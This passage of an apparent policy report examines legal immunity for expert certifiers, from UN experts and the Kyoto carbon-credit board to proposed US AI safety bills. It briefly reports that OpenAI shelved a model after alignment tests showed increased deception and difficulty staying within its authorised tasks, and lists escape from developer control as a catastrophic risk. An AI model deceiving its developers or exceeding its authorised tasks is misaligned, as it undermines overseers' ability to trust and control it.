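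A week later the committee voted 8 to 7, along party lines, to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress* (Greene, 2026) reports Paul's argument that the right to silence protects a witness from prosecution, a danger the pardon had already removed. On his view, Fauci had nothing to fear from honest answers and no right to withhold them. Paul objected to letting a witness accept "a sweeping federal pardon" and then refuse to testify without consequence. Congress also has good reason to ask how the government supervised risky virus research.

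Fauci's lawyer, David Schertler, said the right to silence clearly still applied. Barbara McQuade, a former federal prosecutor, agreed and told Greene that a court would throw out the charge. The pardon covers only conduct up to 19 January 2025, and Republicans had said that any false statement at the hearing could lead to a perjury charge. *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* (Brandenburg, 2026) argues that the hearing was meant to produce answers that differed slightly from something Fauci had said during half a century of public service. Brandenburg adds that the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that the Fifth Amendment protects the innocent.

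The fear of perjury is probably the weaker part of this defence, since courts expect witnesses to avoid perjury by telling the truth. State law is a better reason for silence, because a presidential pardon covers only federal offences and an answer that was harmless under federal law could still help a state prosecutor. But Fauci refused both innocuous and dangerous questions, and a court might not accept the same reason for all of them. Jonathan Shaub, a law professor whom Greene interviewed, said the effect of a pardon on the right to silence seems unsettled. Turley (2026), in *Dr. Fauci’s Contempt of Congress Can Be Challenged*, condemns Fauci's attitude to the public but accepts that Fauci could contest the committee's finding.

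The full Senate normally votes before a contempt case goes to the Justice Department, but the resolution was unlikely to get the 60 votes it needed. Paul said he would skip that vote and deliver the resolution to the department by hand. Donald Sherman, a former lawyer for the committee's Democrats, called this "silly theater" with no legal effect.

By late August the Justice Department had not acted. Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that doubts among administration officials were holding up the case. Fauci had still not been indicted in October, when the scientists Battiston and Sitia defended him in *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition* (2026).

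### What the pardon did not cover

| Source of trouble | Did the pardon remove it? |
|---|---|
| Federal charges over conduct from January 2014 to 19 January 2025 | Yes |
| Charges under state law | No |
| Perjury or false statements in later testimony | No |
| Contempt of Congress in July 2026 | No |
| The cost of lawyers | No |
| Hearings, hostile publicity and calls for prison | No |
| Charges against colleagues | No |

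The contempt charge is a misdemeanour that would carry up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. It is far less serious than the crimes Fauci's critics accuse him of, but the alleged offence arose only after the committee summoned him. A pardon for past conduct can't stop an investigation from creating new legal risks. Shaub thought Fauci's best strategy, if prosecutors charged him, might be to let the case drag on until a Democratic president could drop it, but Fauci would have to pay lawyers until then.

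Colleagues also face legal risk. David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States (Etzel, 2026, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*). Some of the suspicion around the pandemic response has therefore led to a conviction, which makes it harder to dismiss every investigation as revenge, though the plea does not prove anything against Fauci. An adviser with a pardon may also see prosecutors question people who shared their office and email system.

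The clearest effect was on candour. Fauci answered House members' questions at length in 2024, before he was pardoned, but answered none of the senators' questions in 2026, after the pardon. He was silent because his opponents by then controlled the Justice Department and the committee's chairman was calling for his imprisonment, not because of the pardon. But the pardon did not make him feel safe enough to talk, and Paul used it as an argument for forcing him to.

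Battiston and Sitia, who firmly support Fauci, doubt that his silence helped to quell suspicion about scientists' role in the pandemic. The hearing was supposed to show how the research was supervised, but the public learned nothing about that. Under American law, two-thirds of a congressional committee can vote to seek a court order that compels a witness to testify and bars federal and state prosecutors from using the answers, except in a case about lying. Such an order removes the need for silence, so it suits the hearing's purpose better than a pardon, which only makes silence harder to defend. A committee split 8 to 7 between the parties would have needed votes from both to obtain one.

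The effect on willingness to serve is much less certain. Battiston and Sitia predict that the best experts will avoid advisory committees if every judgment in an emergency can later become evidence of a crime. They point out that Anders Tegnell in Sweden and Christian Drosten in Germany also faced fierce criticism over their pandemic advice, but nobody there publicly accused them of crimes. The prediction is plausible, but Luciano Maiani made a similar one when he resigned after the L'Aquila verdict, and Italy's commission still found new members.

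The prospect of a pardon would be a poor way to persuade experts to join a safety panel, because they can't predict whether they will receive one. Nobody who joined the pandemic response in 2020 could have known that a president would pardon Fauci five years later, or that the pardon would not cover Morens. Experts need protection that already exists when they decide whether to join, such as the immunity that UN law gives experts on mission for their official words and acts.

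## Immunity for international experts: UN panels and the Kyoto carbon-credit board

UN experts get their immunity from the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, a treaty that the General Assembly approved on 13 February 1946. Its preamble bases this immunity on the UN Charter, which grants officials the protections they need for the "independent exercise of their functions" (United Nations, 1946). The aim was to stop governments from putting pressure on people who work for the UN.

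The treaty does not protect every expert who works on a UN-sponsored problem. It did not cover the board that approved carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol. The main public documents on the UN's scientific panel on AI do not say whether the treaty covers the panel's members.

### What the 1946 Convention protects

Section 22 of the Convention covers "experts on missions", people who work for the UN without joining its staff, such as a lawyer who investigates abuses for a human rights body. States that have joined the treaty may not arrest or detain them, or seize their baggage, during the mission. These experts also have immunity from legal process of every kind for what they say, write or do in the course of the mission.

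This immunity covers criminal charges as well as lawsuits. The American law that protects FDA advisers is narrower and bars only claims for damages. If the L'Aquila scientists had been on a UN mission, Judge Billi could not have tried them without the UN's consent.

Experts are protected from arrest only during the mission, but their immunity for official words and acts continues afterwards. Otherwise a claimant could wait until the mission ended and then sue. An expert appointed for three years would know from the start when lawsuits could begin, and might write more cautiously as that date approached.

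Under section 23, the immunity belongs to the UN and not to the expert. The Secretary-General has "the right and the duty" to waive it if, in his opinion, the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Because he judges both conditions, a victim can hardly enforce the duty, and an expert can't veto a waiver. An expert accused of taking a bribe should expect to lose the immunity, while one who made an honest scientific mistake would probably keep it. The decision might, however, fall to a Secretary-General who took office after the expert had signed.

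### What happens when a state objects

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has twice decided whether immunity applied to an expert in a dispute with their own government.

Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was preparing a report on human rights and young people for a UN sub-commission. From 1987 Romania prevented him from travelling to Geneva, saying he was ill. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention*, Romania argued that an expert gained the treaty's protection only on leaving for a journey connected with the mission, and at home was protected only for actual work on the mission. If the court had agreed, a government could have removed most of an expert's protection by refusing a passport.

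The International Court of Justice held in its *Advisory Opinion of 15 December 1989* that section 22 applies to missions that involve no travel, and to experts in the country where they live or hold citizenship. It also held that a person is an expert on mission because of the nature of the work, not because of their administrative position. The opinion came more than two years after Romania began to keep Mazilu at home, and a week before a revolution overthrew the government responsible.

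Param Cumaraswamy's dispute was about money, so it is closer to what a safety certifier might face. In 1994 the UN Commission on Human Rights appointed Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, to monitor the independence of judges. In November 1995 a legal magazine published an interview in which he discussed complaints that companies were manipulating the Malaysian courts. Several companies sued him for defamation.

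The UN's lawyers concluded that he had spoken in his official capacity, since the article referred to his UN role and the quoted passages concerned the allegations he was supposed to investigate. On 15 January 1997 they asked Malaysia to inform its courts promptly of his immunity (United Nations, 1998). Malaysia did not pass on the UN's finding, and its judges allowed the first case to proceed. A UN council eventually asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion and called on Malaysia to halt the lawsuits in the meantime (International Court of Justice, *Immunity from Legal Process*, 1999).

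On 29 April 1999 the International Court of Justice decided by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy had immunity for what he said in the interview. It said Malaysia should have told its courts about the UN's finding. National courts must presume such a finding correct unless there are the most compelling reasons to set it aside, and they must deal with immunity before anything else in the case. The court also said Cumaraswamy should not have to pay the costs that Malaysian courts had imposed on him.

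Later that year Malaysia promised to respect the opinion, according to the United Nations' *Applicability of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities* (1999). The 1946 treaty makes such an opinion binding on both sides of the dispute, although the court's advisory opinions are not normally binding.

The presumption helps experts because it makes the UN's view of what counts as official work very hard to challenge. But Cumaraswamy still spent more than two years as a defendant after the UN had declared him immune. He also had the support of the UN's lawyers, which an adviser with a less clear status might not get.

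### The board that approved carbon credits

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, investors who financed a project that reduced emissions in a developing country could receive one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it saved. Rich countries could count the credits towards their emissions targets, so companies could sell them. This scheme was called the Clean Development Mechanism, and its Executive Board approved methods for measuring the savings, accredited the auditors who checked projects, registered the projects and issued the credits.

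The board was a certifier, since a project earned no credits without its approval. If it rejected a wind farm that expected to sell 200,000 credits a year at €10 each, the investors would lose €2 million a year in expected revenue, and they would know the board was responsible.

The members served in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, and in 2005 they told the treaty's member countries that they feared being sued in national courts. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) examined the danger in a note for the governments, *Privileges and immunities for individuals serving on constituted bodies* (2005). It rated the risk as low for advisers, but expected more risk for decision-makers and for technical experts whose recommendations the decision-makers had to rely on. An expert without the power to decide can therefore face legal risk like a certifier's.

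The secretariat also expected claims over conflicts of interest and leaked business secrets. Libel was another risk, because the board had to find "fraud, malfeasance or incompetence" by an auditor before it could open certain reviews. If the finding became public and proved wrong, the auditor could sue.

Germany, which hosts the secretariat in Bonn, had agreed to give board members immunity for their official work. Other countries did so by agreement when they hosted a meeting. Elsewhere the members had no immunity. A member from Brazil who helped reject a project at a meeting in Bonn could still face a claim in a Brazilian court, which had no duty to apply an agreement between the UN and Germany. The UNFCCC thought the agreement would at best be evidence that a personal lawsuit was inappropriate.

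Governments had tried to extend the German protection by changing the board's rules. Under the new rules, electronic votes counted as decisions taken in Germany, even if members cast them from home in Tokyo or Pretoria. But if a member were sued in Tokyo, a judge there would have decided whether to accept this.

### Why the board's members were not UN experts

The secretariat twice asked the UN's Office of Legal Affairs about the obvious solution, treating board members as experts on mission under the 1946 Convention. Both replies were discouraging.

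The first, dated 30 March 2006, appears in the UNFCCC's *Consultations entre le secrétariat et le Secrétaire général* (2006). The lawyers confirmed that outsiders could sue board members over official work, and that the members had no immunity where no agreement applied. Once a meeting was over, the agreement for that meeting protected members only for what they had done for it, not for other board work. The lawyers added that the board itself could be sued.

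According to the second reply, of 30 June 2006, the members were not experts on mission because the Secretary-General had not appointed them and they were not performing a mission for the UN. The bodies set up under the Kyoto Protocol were not UN organs (UNFCCC's *Consultations entre le secrétariat et le Secrétaire général* (2006)). The General Assembly could not solve the problem with a resolution. Countries would have had to amend the 1946 treaty and then their own laws, which the lawyers considered unrealistic.

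The second reason is stronger. The UN has long treated members of the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts treaties, as experts on mission, even though the General Assembly elects them and the Secretary-General does not appoint them. But the Kyoto board answered to the countries that had joined a separate treaty, so its members were not legally working for the UN, even though they met under UN auspices and relied on a secretariat whose staff had UN immunity.

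### The threats and the stopgap

Between October 2006 and August 2007, the board received twelve letters of complaint from businesses, according to the UNFCCC's progress report *Privileges and immunities for individuals serving on constituted bodies* (2007). Most concerned projects or methods that the board had rejected, and others concerned delays or credits it had issued only in part. The companies accused the board of breaking its own procedures and treating similar projects differently. Some claimed to have lost several million euros. In disputes over two projects, companies demanded that the board revoke its decision and reserved the right to sue.

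The next report, the UNFCCC's *Privileges and immunities for individuals serving on constituted bodies* (2008), describes letters from five more complainants between January and September 2008. One suspected a reviewer of a conflict of interest. Another asked the board to accept binding arbitration and said it would otherwise keep the option of going to court. Neither report mentions a lawsuit against a member.

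The board changed its position in some cases. In two of the twelve cases from the first period, it registered the project or issued the credits after considering new or additional information from the companies. In another, it reconsidered a recommendation from its technical panel and suggested a different procedure. These may have been good decisions, since an appeal is meant to bring out information the first decision missed. But a member with no immunity at home had a personal reason to find the new information convincing.

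All of this pressure came from applicants the board had disappointed. If it issued credits for emissions cuts that never happened, the climate damage was spread across the world and no company had a reason to complain. Fear of blame would therefore have encouraged false clearances on this board, although it is usually expected to make experts refuse too much.

In late 2006, as a stopgap, governments told the head of the secretariat to advise board members who ran into trouble, deal with complaints and contact the governments concerned. The secretariat hired a lawyer for the board, held the 2007 meetings in Bonn and answered the companies' letters for it. Better-reasoned decisions also gave companies less to challenge. However, governments acknowledged in 2007 that the stopgap had not dealt with the members' lack of immunity.

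A permanent solution was much harder to agree on. Amending the Kyoto Protocol would have taken a three-quarters majority if consensus failed, followed by years of ratification, and would have bound only the countries that ratified. A decision by the member countries would have been quicker, but each would still have had to put it into national law. In April 2009, Australia and other countries expressed concern about the limited immunities (IISD, 2009). A draft from the following year still had square brackets around the disputed text, including the word "privileges" and the proposal to protect people on other climate bodies (UNFCCC, 2010).

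The UNFCCC's *Privileges and immunities for individuals serving on constituted bodies* (2012) shows that negotiators were still working on immunity in 2012. A later decision, which refers to the Kyoto Protocol's Doha Amendment of December 2012, notes the "strong interest" of another Kyoto body, the Compliance Committee, in seeing the arrangements concluded (the Gender Climate Tracker's *Compliance Committee (Kyoto Protocol)*). So the carbon-credit board's members still had no general immunity at least seven years after the board had raised the problem.

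The board members kept registering projects and issuing credits throughout, which is evidence against the idea that certifiers stop work when they lack immunity. But the threat was of civil claims rather than prison, and nobody seems to have carried it out. *Privileges and immunities for individuals serving on bodies established by these organizations* (Miller, 2007), a survey for the climate secretariat, also suggests that the danger was small. The secretariat contacted 55 international organisations, and none of the 29 that replied described a claim against a member of an expert or advisory body. None of them had bought insurance against experts' mistakes. The World Health Organization had looked into it but gave up, partly because the risk was too hard to assess.

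The survey may understate the danger to the Kyoto board. Many of the organisations had immunity, which discourages claims, and most of their experts did not make decisions worth millions to a particular company. The UN's food agency told Miller that it did not see how anyone could sue an individual over a collective decision. Miller replied that this holds for an organisation with its own legal personality. Where the body has none, suing a member may be easier than suing the body.

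### A private certifier without immunity

RINA, an Italian company that inspects ships, claimed immunity on different grounds. It had certified the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, a Panamanian-flagged ferry, on Panama's behalf. The ferry sank in the Red Sea in February 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Relatives and survivors sued RINA in Genoa, where it is based. RINA replied that it had been exercising Panama's sovereign powers and therefore shared the immunity that states have in one another's courts.

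In *LG and Others v Rina* (C-641/18), the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in May 2020, holding that acting for a state was not enough to make the work sovereign. It left the Genoa court to check the facts. RINA had worked for the shipowner for a fee under a commercial contract, checking the ship against requirements that others had written. If a ship lost its certificate, the law barred it from sailing as a penalty; RINA had no such power of its own. The ruling settled only that the court could hear the case, so the families still had to prove that RINA had been negligent and had caused the deaths.

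A private firm that a developer hired to certify its AI system would be in much the same position as RINA, even if a government had authorised the firm to issue certificates. A UN panel would be in a different position because its immunity would come from a treaty and its members would have no contract with the developer. A panel on superintelligence would also have to write much of the safety standard itself, which looks more like using public power than checking a ship's hull against a rulebook does.

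This distinction puts immunity roughly where it is least dangerous. The firms that certified the Brumadinho dam and PIP's quality controls earned fees from the companies they were judging, and immunity from lawsuits would have removed one of the few pressures on them not to favor those companies.

### Victims without a remedy

The main objection to immunity is that people harmed by an expert's mistake may have nowhere to take a claim. Defenders reply that immunity only moves the dispute out of the national courts. Section 29 of the 1946 Convention requires the UN to provide a way of settling private-law disputes, such as those over contracts or injuries. Miller explains that if somebody brings a claim over an expert's official work, the UN tells them to claim against the organisation instead, and the claim can go to arbitration. On this view, victims can still seek compensation, and the UN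 can afford to pay it more easily than an individual expert could.

The UN does not always keep its side of this arrangement. In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, whose sewage had contaminated a tributary of the country's main river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people. In November 2011, lawyers filed claims with the UN for some 5,000 victims. The UN replied in February 2013 that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. It never set up the claims commission that its agreement with Haiti provided for.

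The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not rely on its immunity while refusing the settlement procedure it had promised in return. A federal appeal court rejected this argument in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), holding that the treaty grants the immunity and requires the UN to offer a settlement procedure, but does not make the first depend on the second. In December 2016, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and governments provided only a small part of the money.

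The reply to the objection is therefore sound for ordinary claims but doubtful for catastrophes. A visitor who slips on the stairs at UN headquarters can go to an internal claims board and then to arbitration. But if a UN panel wrongly declared a technology safe, its victims would be challenging a judgment of great public importance. The UN could easily call that judgment a policy matter and refuse to hear their claims, as it did with the Haitians.

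The UN could avoid this by arranging compensation before the panel started work. It could accept binding arbitration for claims over the certificate and set up a fund that developers had to pay into. In March 2006, the UN's lawyers similarly recommended that any immunity for the Kyoto board come with a procedure for settling disputes. A fund would help the victims of an AI accident, but it would be no use in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

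### Whether members of the UN's AI panel are immune

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members serve three-year terms, assesses research and does not certify systems. The UN General Assembly created it through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which does not mention immunity. Neither does the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, which listed the position as unpaid, or its *FAQ* on the panel. Whether the members have immunity is therefore unsettled, at least on the public record, although they have a much stronger case for it than the Kyoto board had.

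| | Kyoto carbon-credit board | International Law Commission | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Countries in the climate treaties | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the members | Countries in the Kyoto Protocol | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Do members serve in a personal capacity? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
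| Are they experts on mission? | No, according to UN lawyers in 2006 | Yes, in UN practice | Probably, but not confirmed |

The General Assembly established the AI panel "within the United Nations", so the main reason for excluding the Kyoto board from immunity does not apply to the panel. Miller states the general rule that people who serve on UN bodies in a personal capacity are immune as experts on mission. The Mazilu opinion, which emphasizes the nature of the work, also supports immunity for the panel's members.

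The argument against the members rests on the UN lawyers' other reason from 2006. The Secretary-General only recommended the AI panel's members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. If appointment by the Secretary-General were essential, they would fail the test, but so would the members of the International Law Commission. A claimant could also argue that the panel's members are not really working for the UN, because it does not review or approve the panel's findings. That argument is weak, because section 22 exists to protect independent work, and Cumaraswamy did not need the UN's approval for his opinions either.

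A signed declaration would help show whether the panel's members are experts on mission. The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) require such experts to promise in writing that they will act only in the UN's interests and take no instructions from governments. If the panel's members signed this declaration, the UN has presumably treated them as experts on mission from the start. The Secretary-General could also settle the question by announcing their status, and the Cumaraswamy ruling suggests that national courts should give his view great weight.

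Even then, the immunity would cover only work for the panel. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs it, also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* and is co-president of LawZero, an AI research organisation. His statements in those roles are not part of a UN mission. Interviews are harder to classify, since a journalist may ask him about both the panel's report and his own opinions. When the General Assembly appointed the members, one speaker urged them to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The members could also use those procedures to set out who speaks for the panel and when.

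A certificate for superintelligence would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so if the panel declared a system safe to build, a claimant could argue that it had gone beyond its mission and that its members had lost their immunity for that statement. The General Assembly would need to pass a new resolution adding certification to the mandate before the panel began the work, and should confirm the members' immunity in that resolution.

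## What existing AI panels and institutes are asked to declare

Neither the UN's scientific panel on AI nor the other official bodies that study the most advanced AI systems have a mandate to certify anything. They review research or run tests and report the results, and a government or a company decides what to do next. Their members have therefore never had to sign the kind of declaration that put the engineers at Brumadinho at legal risk. Three bills proposed in the US Congress in 2026 would move closer to requiring such a signed declaration.

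The closest thing to an AI certificate at present is in EU law. The AI Act of 2024 provides for notified bodies, the same kind of private company that approved PIP's quality system, to assess some high-risk products, such as certain facial recognition systems. These bodies must carry liability insurance unless a state takes on the liability. They certify that a product meets the act's requirements for a particular use. A developer does not need a certificate to release a large general-purpose model.

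### Panels that review the evidence

The UN General Assembly asked its 40-member AI panel to analyse existing research, so the panel does not test systems itself. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI, so even if the panel's mandate were widened to include certification, it could not assess a superintelligence that an army was building.

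The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and presented it to governments in Geneva that month. The report warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait and said that "we can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations (2026)). Proof of such knowledge can matter in court. In Japan, the minutes of two advisory committees helped to convict Akihito Matsumura by proving that an official had read a warning. A panel that publishes warnings creates the same kind of evidence against governments, while taking on little risk itself.

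The panel's membership is better suited to summarising research than to certifying products. A United Nations release describes the members as independent of any government, company or institution, but the UN's *Panel Members* lists research leaders at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The General Assembly dealt with this by requiring members to keep disclosing their conflicts of interest and by allowing no more than two from one employer. If the panel started certifying systems, a Google DeepMind employee would have to stand aside whenever Google applied. They should probably stand aside for Google's competitors too, since refusing a competitor would help their employer.

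The US government would also give little weight to a certificate from the panel. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, a US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent. Guterres said the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies.

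Governments commissioned the separate International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs this report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The report summarises what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and recommends no policies. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or of the governments that supported it, but the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. If somebody sued over the report, Bengio would be the obvious defendant. His work on it is not a UN mission, so any immunity he has as a UN expert would not protect him.

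The report deals with disagreement by describing the range of opinion. According to the first edition, from January 2025, some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and some thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report did not name the experts or give the number who held each view, so a government looking for "broad scientific consensus" could not tell whether the split was even or ninety to ten. Unlike an FDA reviewer who objected to a drug, a contributor who thought the report too reassuring could not later use the published text to prove having held that view.

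### Institutes that test models

The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models before and after release. It is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. In a 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, the institute said that its tests are not comprehensive safety assessments and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. When it tested an Anthropic model with its American counterpart later that year, the two institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

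These statements are accurate and would be useful in court. Under English law, an organisation cannot use a notice to escape liability for negligently causing a death. But a sentence explaining what a test can show is probably different, because it affects whether anyone could reasonably have relied on the result. Even with these statements, if a developer announces that the British government tested its model, many people will take that to mean the government approved it.

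The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Informal instructions are hard to trace afterwards. At L'Aquila, only an intercepted telephone call revealed what Guido Bertolaso wanted from the scientists he was sending.

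Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models in the United States before release, but even senators have found it hard to learn who clears them. In August 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four colleagues wrote a letter criticising the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). They asked which agencies and officials evaluate the risk and decide on release, naming the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council among the possibilities (Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026)). People injured by a model that passed such a review would find it even harder to work out whose judgment to challenge.

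### Developers that refuse their own models

For now, the company that built a model usually decides whether it is safe enough to release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited reports that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

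OpenAI decided not to release the model despite strong commercial reasons to do so, which shows that a company can refuse under pressure without an outside certifier. At Brumadinho, by contrast, engineers who had calculated a failing result allegedly changed their method until the dam passed. But OpenAI's refusal was not very expensive, because it released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a system would be harder for a company with no replacement coming and a competitor about to release its own.

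OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. Outsiders noticed the refusal because a planned product did not appear. They would have no comparable way to notice a model that barely passed after somebody adjusted a test. One well-publicised refusal is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a company's approvals are.

A company that holds back a high-risk model alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and an agreement among competitors to do so would normally raise antitrust questions. A bill that the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) described in July covers AI companies that coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of such models. The companies must act only to reduce security risks and must give written notice first. This is one of the few proposals that would make holding back a model less risky. Most of the others deal with what happens after release.

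*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with a White House task force to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline. The auditors, who will join the companies' internal reviewers, will start work before the standards are due. Each will work for the company it audits, as TÜV SÜD did for Vale.

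### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | Government control over release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve an advanced model before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
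| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models | Revised bill without a formal Republican sponsor |

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to requiring a safety certificate. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the existing "voluntary" review may already work much like a permit. Under the bill, a private verifier would assess the model and the regulator would then approve it. If the model later killed people, neither the verifier nor the regulator could easily argue that the developer would have released it anyway, because release without approval would be illegal.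 Federal officials would still be immune from negligence suits, but a private verifier would need protection written into the law or good insurance.

The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators instead of private verifiers, placing them inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. Jacobs said it combined civil penalties with emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Models would have to meet government safety standards.

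This design would give both evaluators and victims some protection. Federally employed evaluators would have the same immunity as FDA reviewers, but the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors, so evaluators' protection would depend on how the agency hired them. Victims could sue the developer, because the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Few certifiers in earlier cases worked under such an arrangement. The women with PIP implants, for example, sued the certifier partly because the manufacturer had collapsed.

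The bill would also let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain meaningful human oversight. An evaluator could more easily certify that a company had stayed within a measured limit than that its model was safe. The agency, not the evaluator, would be responsible for choosing the limit.

None of the three bills is law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would then take another 18 months to come into effect. Hashim considers this delay the Act's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

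### What a verifier would sign under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). That version contains unusually detailed rules for private verifiers. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text is still the best example of how Congress might treat a verifier that makes a mistake.

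The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to retain a verifier licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The verifier would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each.

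This resembles the FDA's comparison of benefits and risks, and it lets a verifier approve a model without claiming that it is harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would save 1,000 lives through better medicine and has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 50,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths, so the model passes. A drug reviewer could base such numbers on trials, but the AI verifier would have to estimate most of them. The method stops being useful for superintelligence, because no existing test can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, or about 8,000 expected deaths, from a one-in-a-thousand chance, or about 8 million.

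The verifier would also choose its own tests. To get a licence, it would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every part adequate. That approval would help the verifier defend itself later. The defence would weaken with time, because the under secretary would have to revoke the licence if advances in technology made the methods obsolete.

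The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified posed an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk, even if the verifier had been careful. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the relevant weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the problem arose because the developer had not made them.

An honest verifier that overlooked a weakness nobody could have found would therefore lose its business. Listing every imaginable weakness, as critics say Italian experts did with earthquake warnings after L'Aquila, would not protect a verifier, because the exception requires corrections that would have worked rather than vague concerns. The rule should push verifiers towards specific recommendations, which developers would find awkward to ignore in writing.

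A catastrophe would not by itself prove that the verifier was wrong. In the invented example above, the model properly passed with a 1% chance of contributing to 50,000 deaths. That decision would still have been proper if the deaths then happened, though an under secretary would need a lot of courage to say so after a disaster.

A FRONTIER verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days, or for 90 days after a final written finding, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The MONITOR Act would instead keep a model off the market until the government approved it. So a FRONTIER verifier could more easily argue that the developer had chosen to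 release the model.

The summary lists fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the verification rules, and a ban on material misrepresentations by verifiers. It doesn't mention immunity for verifiers or a new right for victims to sue them, so ordinary negligence law would presumably apply to everything else. A verifier could then lose its licence and also be held liable in court for the same mistake.

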